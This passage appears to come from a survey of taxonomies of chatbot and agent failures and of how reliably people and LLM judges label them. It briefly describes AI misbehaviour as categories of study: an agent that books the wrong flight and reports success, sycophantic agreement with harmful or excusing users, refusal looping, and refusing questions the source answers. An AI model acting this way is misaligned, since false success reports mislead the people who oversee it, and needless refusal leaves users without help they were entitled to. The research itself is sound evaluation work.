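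P(join group *k*) = *n*ₖ / (*n* + *α*) and P(start a new group) = *α* / (*n* + *α*),

where *n*ₖ is the size of group *k* and *α* controls how readily new groups form. If nine comments are in groups of six and three, and *α* is 1, the next comment has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one and a 10% chance of starting its own. The program adjusts these chances according to how well the comment's words match each group.

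The researchers read the comments in each of the 17 resulting groups and then gave the group a name. Many of the names describe something an annotator can see, such as "ignore user question" or "repetition". Others, such as "general quality" and "analysis failure", are vague or require the annotator to guess what happened inside the system.

A taxonomy made this way can only contain errors that somebody has already seen. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* that the 17 groups reflect chatbots at one stage of the technology and may not cover the errors of later chatbots.

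### The integrated taxonomy

The 2021 paper merges the two lists. It keeps the four levels, renames "environment" to "society", and divides each level into violations of form and violations of content. A violation of form breaks a visible convention, such as the convention that a question gets an answer. A violation of content is a fault in a message that follows the conventions. Most of the examples below come from real conversations with Japanese chatbots.

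| Level | Form or content | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Form | Uninterpretable | The bot produces a meaningless word. |
| Utterance | Form | Grammatical error | The bot uses the wrong form of a verb. |
| Utterance | Content | Semantic error | "I am good at raining." |
| Utterance | Content | Wrong information | The bot calls Bob Dylan a member of the Beatles. |
| Response | Form | Ignore question | Asked what it eats, the bot says it likes sports. |
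| Response | Form | Ignore request | Asked to buy something next time, the bot remarks that a costume suits hot weather. |
| Response | Form | Ignore proposal | The user suggests talking about hobbies, and the bot asks which of two travel destinations is better. |
| Response | Form | Ignore greeting | The user says goodbye, and the bot says hello. |
| Response | Content | Ignore expectation | Asked if it has favourite sweets, the bot only says "Yes". |
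| Context | Form | Unclear intention | The bot has said it likes apples, then suddenly remarks that strawberries are delicious. |
| Context | Form | Topic transition error | During a chat about the clarinet, the bot asks what bread the user likes. |
| Context | Form | Lack of information | The bot says "I like" without saying what. |
| Context | Content | Self-contradiction | The bot says it has just joined a company, then that it is a housewife. |
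| Context | Content | Contradiction | The user names a favourite baseball league, and the bot replies that the user doesn't like it. |
| Context | Content | Repetition | The bot says twice that it is looking forward to a film. |
| Society | Form | Lack of sociality | The bot calls the people of a country foolish. |
| Society | Content | Lack of common sense | The bot says that heat stroke is good. |

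To compare the three taxonomies, two expert annotators and ten crowdworkers applied each to the same 599 messages from three chatbots. The researchers first removed or merged a few of the vaguest data-driven types. Annotators could give a message several types, so the researchers adjusted kappa to credit partial agreement. If one annotator chooses only "ignore question" and another chooses both that and "unclear intention", they count as two-thirds in agreement.

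| Taxonomy | Kappa, experts | Kappa, crowdworkers | Messages on which at least half the crowdworkers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | 0.186 | 0.206 | 126 of 599 |
| Data-driven | 0.362 | 0.427 | 347 of 599 |
| Integrated | 0.567 | 0.488 | 507 of 599 |

Much of the improvement came from error types that annotators can check without guessing what caused the error. Crowdworkers who had disagreed over whether a reply showed "non-understanding" or an "unclear intention" could agree that it ignored the user's question. Annotators also agreed on the new type "wrong information" for many replies they had previously split among irrelevance, unclear relations and a lack of common sense.

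These kappas measure agreement on a fairly easy version of the task. At least half of an earlier group of 30 annotators had already found each message inappropriate, so the new annotators only had to say what was wrong with it. The researchers also tested the taxonomy on new conversations, but these came from the same three chatbots as the conversations they had used to design it.

The remaining confusions were all between "unclear intention" and "ignore question", "topic transition error" or "lack of information". In one conversation, a bot asked whether the user had fallen off a concrete sea defence, the user said no, and the bot replied that watermelons don't grow on trees. Some annotators saw an abrupt change of topic, while others saw a faint connection, perhaps between things growing on trees and an earlier mention of death, but could not tell why the bot had said it.

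### What the labels revealed

Higashinaka and colleagues also had the two experts label conversations with two newer neural chatbots, Hobbyist and ILYS-AOBA. Hobbyist is a Japanese version of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. The table shows the share of each bot's errors that belongs to each type. The first three columns are for the older bots, which the paper calls DCM, IRS and DIT.

| Type | DCM | IRS | DIT | Hobbyist | ILYS-AOBA |
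|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore question | 24.4% | 20.6% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Unclear intention | 33.4% | 45.8% | 17.0% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| Wrong information | 0.2% | 0.1% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 18.1% |
| Self-contradiction | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 27.2% | 12.0% |

DCM and IRS mostly ignored questions or made remarks with no clear purpose. The newer bots rarely ignored questions, and more of their errors were false statements and contradictions. From these labels, a developer can see that Hobbyist needs a better memory for what it has said about itself, and that more training on answering questions would not help much. A single quality score would have shown at most that one bot was better than another.

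Wrong information and self-contradiction stand out in the newer bots, but only self-contradiction was rare in all three older ones; wrong information made up more than half of the errors of DIT, an older bot. The comparison is also limited because the labels for each newer bot come from only ten conversations.

The percentages are also shares of errors, not failure rates. Suppose one bot makes 50 errors in 100 replies and another makes 4, and each contradicts itself once. Self-contradiction makes up 2% of the first bot's errors and 25% of the second's, but both contradict themselves in 1% of replies. The table therefore shows which problems remained, but not that newer bots contradicted themselves more often.

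### Failures defined by harm

The integrated taxonomy treats a misplaced greeting and a dangerous piece of advice as errors of equal standing. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, instead classify replies by how they could cause harm, and name three effects:

- In the Instigator effect, the system produces harmful content itself. The standard case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down in 2016 after it posted offensive messages.
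- In the Yea-Sayer effect, the system agrees with harmful content from the user or responds to it badly. When someone told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women".
- In the Impostor effect, the system gives unsafe advice where safety is at stake. A participant in a 2018 study told Siri that he or she was taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, and asked how many drinks were allowed that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then.

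The last two effects depend on what the user has said. "I agree with you!" is harmful only in reply to certain messages. Siri's reply wasn't false or offensive, and out of context it would look like an ordinary misheard command. Dinan and colleagues argue that changing the data or the model might reduce the Instigator effect, but that a system must recognise a dangerous situation to avoid the other two.

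Their evidence comes from known incidents and earlier research. They did not measure whether annotators could apply the three categories consistently, and they note that people differ over what is offensive. They also supply software for testing chatbots, which they describe as a first check that can find errors but can't prove there are none. The scheme doesn't cover privacy leaks, systems that work less well for some groups of users, or errors with no obvious potential for harm, such as a forgotten hotel booking. Mehri and colleagues credit the scheme with inspiring further work on safety in dialogue.

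The Yea-Sayer effect is an early description of part of what researchers now call sycophancy. It covers systems that agree with hateful or dangerous statements, but not those that praise a bad business plan or accept incorrect arithmetic.

### Emotional and ethical conversations

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in conversations with upset or evasive users. They started from 298 existing dialogues on subjects such as shoplifting and broken promises, and had a language model derive a personality from each one. A simulated user with that personality then talked to one of five chatbots. In half of the 2,980 conversations, the simulated user also followed an emotional script. The user began by describing the situation with some detachment, then grew angrier, challenged the chatbot, and finally withdrew.

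Deng and colleagues compared the conversations, especially those with low scores, and sorted the recurring problems into three groups:

| Group | Type | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Affective misalignments | Refusal looping | Repeats the same refusal while the user keeps engaging |
| | Escalation mismatch | Gives flat, generic replies as the user gets angrier |
| | Superficial empathy | Offers a stock phrase of sympathy, then moralises |
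| Ethical guidance failures | Inconsistent guidance | Calls an act trivial, then demands full responsibility for it |
| | Collusion with minimization | Accepts the user's excuse in order to get along |
| | Responsibility deflection gap | Refers the user to a doctor instead of addressing who is responsible |
| | Shallow moralizing | Talks about integrity without considering the user's situation |
| Cross-dimensional failures | Affective–ethical trade-off | Gives up ethical clarity for sympathy, or the reverse |

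Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled every conversation. It found at least one breakdown in 64% of GPT-4o's conversations without the emotional script and in 77% with it. An LLM judge had given GPT-4o an average score of about 7.8 out of 10, with its highest score, about 8.4, for respectful tone.

Across the five chatbots, Gemini flagged a breakdown in 84% of conversations based on benign scenarios, even without the emotional script. The real figure for ordinary users is probably much lower, because either Gemini's standard was very strict or the simulated users were unusually difficult.

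To check the labels, three people reviewed 100 conversations, and a majority of them judged 92% of Gemini's annotations appropriate. The reviewers could already see the labels they were judging, so this is weaker evidence than if they had labeled the conversations themselves, and it doesn't show whether two people would independently choose the same type. They also agreed little about which annotations were appropriate (Fleiss' kappa was 0.26), though kappa tends to be low when nearly every case gets the same answer.

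That is doubtful, because almost the same exchange illustrates both "collusion with minimization" and the "affective–ethical trade-off". In the example for the first, a user says that one vase doesn't matter, and the assistant half agrees before urging responsibility. The scheme also leaves out problems unrelated to feelings or ethics, such as invented facts.

### Task dialogues and agents

A conversation with a task can fail without any obviously bad reply, for example if the user never mentions a price range and the assistant never asks. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, built a program that reads the first part of a task-oriented conversation and predicts whether the whole will fail. To interpret its predictions, they defined four types of failure:

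- Information incompleteness means that the speakers never settle all the details the task requires.
- Contradiction or misalignment means that the system and the user disagree about facts or requirements.
- State instability means that details such as the price range keep changing and never settle.
- Task drift or domain confusion means that the conversation leaves the user's goal or mixes up two tasks, such as finding a restaurant and finding a museum.

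These types describe the course of a conversation, so a failure such as "state instability" can't be located in a single reply. Most of Higashinaka's types, by contrast, describe a single message.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used automatic rules to choose 15 failed conversations of each of four broad types. In a human review, 56 of the 60 kept their type. The rules had labelled the other four as incompleteness or instability, which often occur together. Kappa between the rules and the human labels was about 0.91, far above the figures for the chatbot taxonomies, but four broad types are easier to tell apart than 17, and no type was rare in the sample. Nourbakhsh and colleagues stress that the labels are an aid to interpretation and not an established truth.

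A larger problem is that the conversations come from MultiWOZ, a collection in which people played both the customer and the booking system, so the taxonomy describes failures between humans. Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024), in *CoPrUS*, found almost no miscommunication in MultiWOZ, and suspect that crowdworkers paid for good dialogues produced unrealistically smooth ones. The rule for success may also have created some of the failures, because a hotel, restaurant or train conversation counts as successful only if it includes a confirmed booking. A conversation in which the customer wanted only a phone number could therefore be classed as a failure. The taxonomy also has no category for flattery or invented facts.

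Other taxonomies cover agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. For *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 recorded attempts by seven models at four agent benchmarks. They divide failures into errors in planning and acting, in monitoring progress, and in judging the outcome. If an agent books the wrong flight and reports success, for example, the report would be an error in judging the outcome. They also link each failure to a missing skill, such as tracking the current state or following a policy.

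The main support offered for the scheme is that some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. Linking a failure to a skill is useful to people who train models, but the link is an inference. A transcript can show that an agent used an old address, but not directly whether it lost track of the new one or decided to ignore it. Because the material consists of benchmark tasks, the scheme covers little of what can go wrong in conversations where the user has no fixed goal.

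### What recurs and what is new

The comparison below matches failure types that cover roughly the same problem in different taxonomies. It also draws on Potts and Sudhof's types of invisible failure and on three more agent taxonomies. *TRAIL* (2025) classifies errors in records of agents' work, *ToolCritic* (2025) covers mistakes with tools during a conversation, and *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists ten types of agent failure.

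| Problem | Integrated taxonomy (2021) | Similar types elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Self-contradiction; contradiction | Inconsistent guidance (Deng and colleagues); contradiction or misalignment (Nourbakhsh and colleagues); contradiction unravel (Potts and Sudhof) |
| Repetition | Repetition | Refusal looping (Deng and colleagues); death spiral (Potts and Sudhof); step loop (*Diagnosing with Insights*) |
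| Losing the topic or goal | Topic transition error | Task drift (Nourbakhsh and colleagues); drift (Potts and Sudhof); goal deviation (*TRAIL*) |
| Not doing what the user asked | Ignore question, request or proposal | Silent mismatch (Potts and Sudhof); instruction unfollowing (*Diagnosing with Insights*) |
| Offensive content | Lack of sociality | Instigator effect (Dinan and colleagues) |
| Malformed language | Uninterpretable; grammatical error; semantic error | None |
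| Confident fabrication | Wrong information, in part | Confidence trap (Potts and Sudhof) |
| Sycophancy | None | Yea-Sayer effect, in part (Dinan and colleagues); collusion with minimization (Deng and colleagues) |
| Answering or acting too early | None | Premature tool call (*ToolCritic*); premature termination (*Diagnosing with Insights*) |

Contradiction, repetition and losing track of the conversation appear in taxonomies from different decades, languages and kinds of system, which is good evidence that they are real and lasting problems. Recent taxonomies no longer include malformed language, as expected given how fluent current models are.

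Language models have made the failures in the last three rows prominent. Confident fabrication differs from the 2021 type "wrong information", which Higashinaka and colleagues reserve for statements so clearly wrong that the reader struggles to make sense of them, such as a claim that Bob Dylan was a Beatle. A plausible but invented court case falls outside that type and is more dangerous, because the reader has no reason to question it.

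Premature answers matter more now that assistants take actions for users. A small-talk chatbot had little need to ask a question before replying, but an agent that books a flight before learning the date makes a costly mistake.

The integrated taxonomy has no type for sycophancy, and its "contradiction" type covers any message that contradicts or denies what the user has said, even if the user is wrong. If a user claims that three nights at £90 cost £240, the definition covers a reply that corrects the sum but not one that praises the user's budgeting. Annotators would presumably use common sense and not mark the correction as an error. The definition comes from a time when a bot that denied the user's words had usually failed to understand them.

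A fixed list will keep missing new types of error in this way. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) tried to automate the search for them. They trained a program on some error types, hid the rest, and tested whether it could group the hidden ones correctly. When they hid a quarter of the types in Soda-Eval, the program's accuracy was 39% on the hidden types, where random guessing scored 10%, and 41% on the known ones. A language model then drafts a definition for each new group. The program still put most cases in the wrong group, so a person would have to review the results, but the method could help them find errors missing from the list.

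### One reply, several labels

Even where two taxonomies cover the same reply, they may classify it by different features. The assistant that suggested chicken satay to a user with an allergic guest would get these labels:

| Taxonomy | Probable label | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Contradiction or misalignment | The reply's conflict with the user's requirements |
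| *TRAIL* | Context handling failure | The presumed cause, which is that the model lost earlier information |
| Dinan and colleagues | Impostor effect | The possible harm |
| Integrated taxonomy | No clear match | The reply answers the question and denies nothing the user said |

*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites a simpler taxonomy that divides chatbot errors into hallucinations (fabricated or unsupported content) and omissions. In this taxonomy, the satay reply would probably count as an omission because it lacks a warning.

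The same word can also mean different things in different taxonomies. Steindl and colleagues call a failure to understand a misunderstanding if the listener doesn't notice it at first, and a non-understanding if the listener notices it at once. In the theory-driven taxonomy of 2015, a misunderstanding was an error such as the bot taking "suika", the Japanese word for watermelon, to mean the travel card Suica. A non-understanding was a reply that was false or inappropriate given what the user had just said. Counts of "misunderstandings" from the two schemes therefore can't be meaningfully added together.

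Taxonomies also differ in how many failures they count. *TRAIL* allows many per record, and its annotators found 841 errors in 148 records. *ToolCritic* reports only the main error in each turn, because one mistake often causes others. *Aegis* (2025), a taxonomy of agents' failures in their software environments, counts only the first step that failed and ignores slips that the agent corrected itself. The Edinburgh conversation had five failures spread over four replies, so the count is five under *TRAIL*'s rule, four under *ToolCritic*'s and one under *Aegis*'s.

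## Can people and models label failures reliably?

Trained people label specific failures more consistently than they rate general qualities, but they still disagree about many individual replies. Language models do the same work for far less money, but their accuracy varies widely with the model and the type of failure. Labelling errors matter most when failures are rare. For example, a labeller that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies can make a rare failure appear nearly twice as common as it is.

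### Labels and ratings on the same conversations

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compared failure labels with ordinary ratings. Forty-six undergraduates talked to four chatbots, producing 100 conversations with each bot. The conversations averaged 30 turns, about 15 of them from the bot.

In ABC-Eval, annotators answer 16 yes-or-no questions about every reply. Most questions concern failures, such as the bot contradicting itself, ignoring what the user just said or getting a fact wrong. Others concern neutral or good behaviour, such as changing the topic or showing empathy. Many of the questions adapt types from Higashinaka's integrated taxonomy. Annotators from the same company also rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, once for each reply and once for each whole conversation, and compared pairs of conversations side by side.

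Before starting on a group of labels, each annotator practised on three conversations written to include difficult cases, and saw the correct answers with explanations after each one. Annotators who made more than two mistakes on the last conversation could not continue with that group. For two of the eight groups, the limit was one mistake.

Finch and colleagues reached this design through a series of pilots. In the first, annotators handled four to nine labels at a time and complained that they couldn't keep track of them. Agreement was 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works for ordered ratings. In the second, annotators handled one to four labels at a time, and agreement rose to 0.49. The second pilot also had more highly educated annotators, but agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50 even among those with graduate-level education.

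In the full study, annotators agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. Finch and colleagues also found that the labels explained more of the variance in quality, as measured by the students' own ratings of their conversations. Labels for empathy, relevance, contradictions and common sense were the best predictors. Labels for factual errors were poor predictors, perhaps because many students didn't notice the errors.

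The labels were also often better at distinguishing the bots. The table shows how many of the six possible pairs of the four bots differed significantly under each method, using 32 conversations per bot.

| Behaviour label | Pairs distinguished | Closest rated quality | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 5 | Consistency | 2 | 2 | 1 |
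| Incorrect fact | 6 | Informativeness | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lack of empathy | 5 | Emotional understanding | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Irrelevant reply | 2 | Relevance | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Relevance is the exception, since rating each reply worked slightly better than labelling it.

Developers can also interpret the failure rates from these labels directly. About 15–20% of the bots' replies violated common sense, about 10% ignored the user and about 5% contradicted something the bot had said. If contradictions occurred independently in 5% of replies, a conversation with 15 replies would have a 54% chance of containing at least one.

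The median annotator needed 25.6 minutes to apply all 16 labels to a conversation, or 15.2 minutes to apply the smaller set that Finch and colleagues recommend. Rating every reply took 19.9 minutes, a side-by-side comparison took 4.4, and rating the whole conversation took 2.8. They recommend rating the whole conversation if the only goal is to measure overall quality.

### Why a yes-or-no question is easier

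Suppose two annotators read a conversation in which the bot says it has no pets and later mentions its dog. Both notice the contradiction, but when they rate consistency from 1 to 5, the first gives a 4 because the other 14 replies were fine, and the second gives a 2 because the mistake made the bot seem dishonest. They agree about what happened but disagree about how serious it was and what the numbers mean. If they are instead asked whether each reply contradicts an earlier one, both answer yes for the reply about the dog and no for the other 14.

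A yes label for contradiction is also easier to check than an overall rating of 4, because the annotator can point to the two statements that conflict but not to the part of a conversation that makes it a 4. This is probably why corrected examples worked in ABC-Eval's training, since the researchers could explain why an answer was wrong.

But to label a contradiction, an annotator still has to remember the earlier statement and decide whether the two conflict. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) gives results for 1,634 ABC-Eval replies that two people labelled separately. We can use these to calculate how often both people flagged the same reply, and an approximate kappa. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports how well annotators from the same company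 agreed when rating whole conversations. The last column of the table gives that agreement for the rated quality closest to each label.

| Label | Flagged by each annotator, on average | Flagged by both | Kappa | Agreement on the closest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 122 | 83 | 0.65 | 0.41 (informativeness) |
| Ignores the user | 170 | 105 | 0.57 | 0.30 (relevance) |
| Repetition | 129 | 76 | 0.55 | 0.36 (consistency) |
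| Irrelevant reply | 261 | 142 | 0.46 | 0.30 (relevance) |
| Lack of empathy | 231 | 119 | 0.44 | 0.26 (emotional understanding) |
| Self-contradiction | 101 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.36 (consistency) |

Annotators agreed more on every label than on the corresponding rating, but only slightly more for self-contradiction. Each annotator flagged about 101 replies as self-contradictory, and fewer than half of those were the same. Agreement on consistency was higher (0.51) when annotators picked the more consistent of two conversations, although that figure comes from only 54 pairs. The yes-or-no format therefore helps less with contradictions than the pets example suggests, probably because real contradictions are often vaguer or easier to miss.

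Four of these six kappas are also lower than the 0.567 that Higashinaka's experts reached with the integrated taxonomy, but ABC-Eval's annotators had the harder job of finding the failures themselves.

The choice of annotators also affects ratings. In the study of evaluator groups, four groups rated many of the same conversations: chatbot developers, professional annotators, the students who had held the conversations, and outside students. Agreement between groups rarely exceeded 0.5. The developers tended to find larger differences between the bots than the other groups did, but only three developers took part.

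### Early results with ChatGPT

Finch, Paek and Choi gave nine of the ABC-Eval labels to ChatGPT-3.5. It judged one reply at a time, with the preceding conversation, and explained its reasoning before answering yes or no. When they asked it to label all the replies in a conversation at once, it often skipped some. Adding the examples that had helped human annotators made its labels worse.

ChatGPT agreed with the human labels for self-contradiction 83% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would have agreed about 94% of the time, because people flagged only about 6% of the replies. F1 measures only how well a labeller finds the failures. ChatGPT's F1 for self-contradiction was 0.21, while the two human annotators scored 0.44 against each other. For incorrect facts, the figures were 0.41 and 0.68.

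The most serious problem for measuring failure rates was that ChatGPT flagged too many replies. It labeled 696 of the 1,634 replies as ignoring the user, while each human annotator labeled about 170. A developer relying on ChatGPT's labels would have reported a failure rate of 43% instead of 10%.

Finch and colleagues read 40 disagreements for each label to find their causes. The most common, at 23%, was ChatGPT's poor grasp of everyday life. In one conversation, a user said that no trip was planned, the bot wished the user a wonderful trip, and ChatGPT did not label the reply as contrary to common sense. Forgetting earlier parts of the conversation and stretching the definition of a label each accounted for 14%. ChatGPT was still competitive with classifiers built for single types of failure, and it cost about two cents per label for each conversation, compared with 29 cents to $1.96 for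 a person.

### Detecting breakdowns with ChatChecker

*ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) uses a stronger model, GPT-4o, with a prompt that contains the integrated taxonomy and nine extra error types for task-oriented conversations. For each reply, GPT-4o marks whether the conversation has broken down, meaning it has become hard to continue, and lists every error type that applies.

GPT-4o detected breakdowns with an F1 of 0.832 on a Japanese test set and 0.764 on an English one. The English score is lower than the roughly 0.79 that a program would get by flagging every reply, because the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 65% of the English replies were breakdowns. These figures also imply that GPT-4o flagged roughly 60% of the English replies that people had found acceptable, compared with only about 15% on the Japanese set.

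Naming the type of error was harder. On 2,200 Japanese breakdowns, GPT-4o chose exactly the same types as the annotators 18.8% of the time and shared at least one type with them 53.4% of the time. It listed an average of 1.68 types per breakdown and the annotators listed 1.12, which partly explains why exact matches were rare. The annotators' labels were probably inconsistent too, given how much people disagreed when applying earlier versions of the taxonomy.

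ChatChecker also includes simulated users, played by GPT-4o, some of whom are deliberately uncooperative. Mayr and colleagues tested both kinds on an assistant that helps people set goals. The detector found an average of 4.2 breakdowns in ten conversations with ordinary simulated users and 30.8 with uncooperative ones. The conversations with uncooperative users were longer, but the rate of breakdowns per reply also rose, from 3% to 13%. On a booking system that already broke down often, the difference was small (22.6 and 25.2).

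The same detector produced all these counts, so some of the increase may be false alarms that difficult users provoke. Mayr and colleagues checked conversations by hand and confirmed that uncooperative users had caused real breakdowns, but they don't report how many of the 30.8 were real. The detector's error rate depends on the material. It flagged only 3% of replies in the ordinary goal-setting conversations, so it can't have wrongly flagged 60% of the good ones there.

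### Finding the failure and naming it

To compare judges on RankJudge's three-part task (naming the worse conversation, the flawed exchange and the type of flaw), Tang and colleagues, who call an exchange a "turn", rated both the judges and the conversation pairs on a single scale like the one used for chess players. If a judge has rating *J* and a pair has difficulty *D*, the estimated chance of a completely correct answer is

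P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

The ratings of the 21 judges ranged from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for GPT-OSS 20B. Claude Opus 4.7 was in the middle with 1510. Putting these ratings into the formula, together with the median difficulty of each type of flaw, gives the following chances of getting everything right:

| Flaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
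| Answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant | 92% | 48% | 1% |
| Buries the answer in a muddled structure | 94% | 55% | 2% |
| Invents an answer that the source doesn't contain | over 99% | 98% | 38% |
| Refuses a question that the source answers | over 99% | 98% | 38% |

Tang and colleagues left out the hardest 5% of pairs and those that all the judges got right or all got wrong, so these figures are not overall accuracies. Invented answers were also easier to catch than they would be in an ordinary chat, because every conversation was about a specific document.

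The weaker judges were especially bad at naming the type of failure. When Tang and colleagues dropped this requirement, the ranking of the judges hardly changed (rho was 0.97), but the gap between strong and weak judges narrowed. The weakest judges overused "evasion", meaning an answer that avoids the point. In the most extreme case, evasion's share of a judge's answers was 41.6 percentage points too high, so a failure report produced with that judge would direct developers to the wrong problem.

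The categories caused some of the difficulty. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, despite the automated checks. Eleven of the 17 involved a missing request for clarification, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a question is ambiguous enough to need one.

Judges also seem to be better at finding flaws they inserted themselves. GPT-5.5 wrote the original conversations and ranked second as a judge. In a smaller set written by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other judges barely changed. Developers will therefore probably overestimate a labelling model's performance if they test it on failures it generated.

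Most real labelling involves one conversation at a time, with no better version for comparison. Tang and colleagues tested this by having judges separately score each conversation in 100 pairs of flawed and flawless conversations from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawless conversations more than four points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was less than one point.

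### Failure types that nobody has defined

All these labellers work from a fixed list. Petrak and colleagues built a program to group errors of types that are not listed. A language model first summarises the conversation, focusing on what may have gone wrong, without being given any error definitions. Smaller models then turn the conversation and the summary into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar cases. The algorithm lets a case belong partly to several groups, because a reply that ignores a request may also be off topic.

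Petrak and colleagues compared their program with GPT-4o on three datasets, including ABC-Eval. GPT-4o had an advantage because its prompt defined every failure type, including those the program had never seen. When a quarter of the types were hidden from the program, it was right on 68% of the hidden types in ABC-Eval, compared with 25% for GPT-4o. When three quarters were hidden, the program's lead almost disappeared, with 50% against 49%.

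Language models can describe the new groups fairly well. For a hidden type called "ignore", Llama 3.1 wrote a definition of an "off-topic response" that closely matched the original. For "antisocial", which covered any unsafe or inappropriate behaviour, it wrote a narrower definition about offensive and aggressive language. Anyone who adopted that definition without reading the cases would miss calm but dangerous replies.

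The method isn't ready to measure failure rates. Petrak and colleagues gave it only conversations that ended in an error, so they didn't test whether it would mistake good replies for errors. It also assumes one error per reply, and someone must estimate the number of error types in advance. It would be more useful for sorting failures that people or other programs have already found.

### What labelling errors do to a failure rate

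Two numbers describe a labeller's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it leaves unflagged. The rate it reports is, on average,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose 5% of replies contain a contradiction, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of 1,000 replies, 50 contain a contradiction, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or 47.5. The observed rate is therefore 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flags are wrong.

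The error also makes progress harder to see. If a new version of the assistant cut the true rate in half, to 2.5%, the observed rate would fall only from 9.25% to about 7.1%. With no contradictions, the observed rate would still be 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation. They apply it to the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same for failures:

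true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the example, that gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425/0.85, or 5%.

In practice, nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. A developer has to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues therefore give a formula for the uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate *θ* is

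[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed rate among *n* replies, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of failures and good replies in the calibration set.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 replies and the calibration set contains 100 failures and 100 good replies. The 95% confidence interval around the corrected failure rate of 5% runs from nearly 0% to nearly 10%. With 1,000 good replies and the same 100 failures, it narrows to about 3.3% to 6.7%. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false alarms, so most of the calibration set should be good replies. Lee and colleagues propose a procedure that uses a small pilot to choose the split between failures and good replies.

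Using the judge sometimes makes the estimate less precise. If people label a random sample of 1,000 replies and the true failure rate is 5%, their labels alone give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. Using the same 1,000 replies to calibrate the judge, then correcting its rate for 10,000 replies, gives a margin of about 1.8 points. If the judge's specificity were 99%, that margin would fall to about 1 point. Other ways of combining human and model labels can be more precise, but Lee and colleagues show that they can become biased when the calibration set has a different mix of cases from the test set.

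Reusing one calibration set for several assistants could save work, but the judge's error rates may differ between them, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies as the main risk. Suppose two assistants both truly fail 5% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. If its specificity is 95% for the first assistant's replies and 97% for the second's, the observed failure rates are 9.25% and 7.35%. The second assistant looks better only because its style leads the judge to flag fewer good replies by mistake. A separate calibration set for each assistant avoids this problem, but the correction can still be wrong if the calibration replies differ from the ones in the test.

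The correction also treats the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. In ABC-Eval, the second annotator flagged only about 44% of the replies that the first had labeled self-contradictory (sensitivity), though they agreed on about 96% of the replies that the first had not (specificity). Before using labels like these to calibrate a model, researchers would need to decide which of the disputed replies really contain a contradiction.

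## What do tests built from failure types reveal?

Tests built from failure types show which mistakes a model tends to make. They have shown, for example, that two models with almost the same overall score can have opposite weaknesses. To build such a test, researchers pick a known failure and write conversations in which a model prone to it will give a recognisably wrong answer. The results cover only the failures the researchers picked and the kinds of user they had in mind.

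### From real failures to test conversations

Hy-MultiTurn, which researchers at Tencent and Peking University published in July 2026, is a test of this kind in Chinese. Ye and colleagues read anonymised conversations in which a large Chinese chatbot had gone wrong, and found six recurring mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | Apply a fact that the user mentioned in passing | The user complains about cat hair, and much later asks for flowers. |
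| Precise execution | Follow dozens of rules and carry every change through | Adding sesame oil to a recipe limited to ten ingredients means removing another one everywhere. |
| Constraint synthesis | Combine the latest versions of facts that keep changing | A monthly price goes from 99 to 79 to 129 and back to 99, and the annual price depends on it. |
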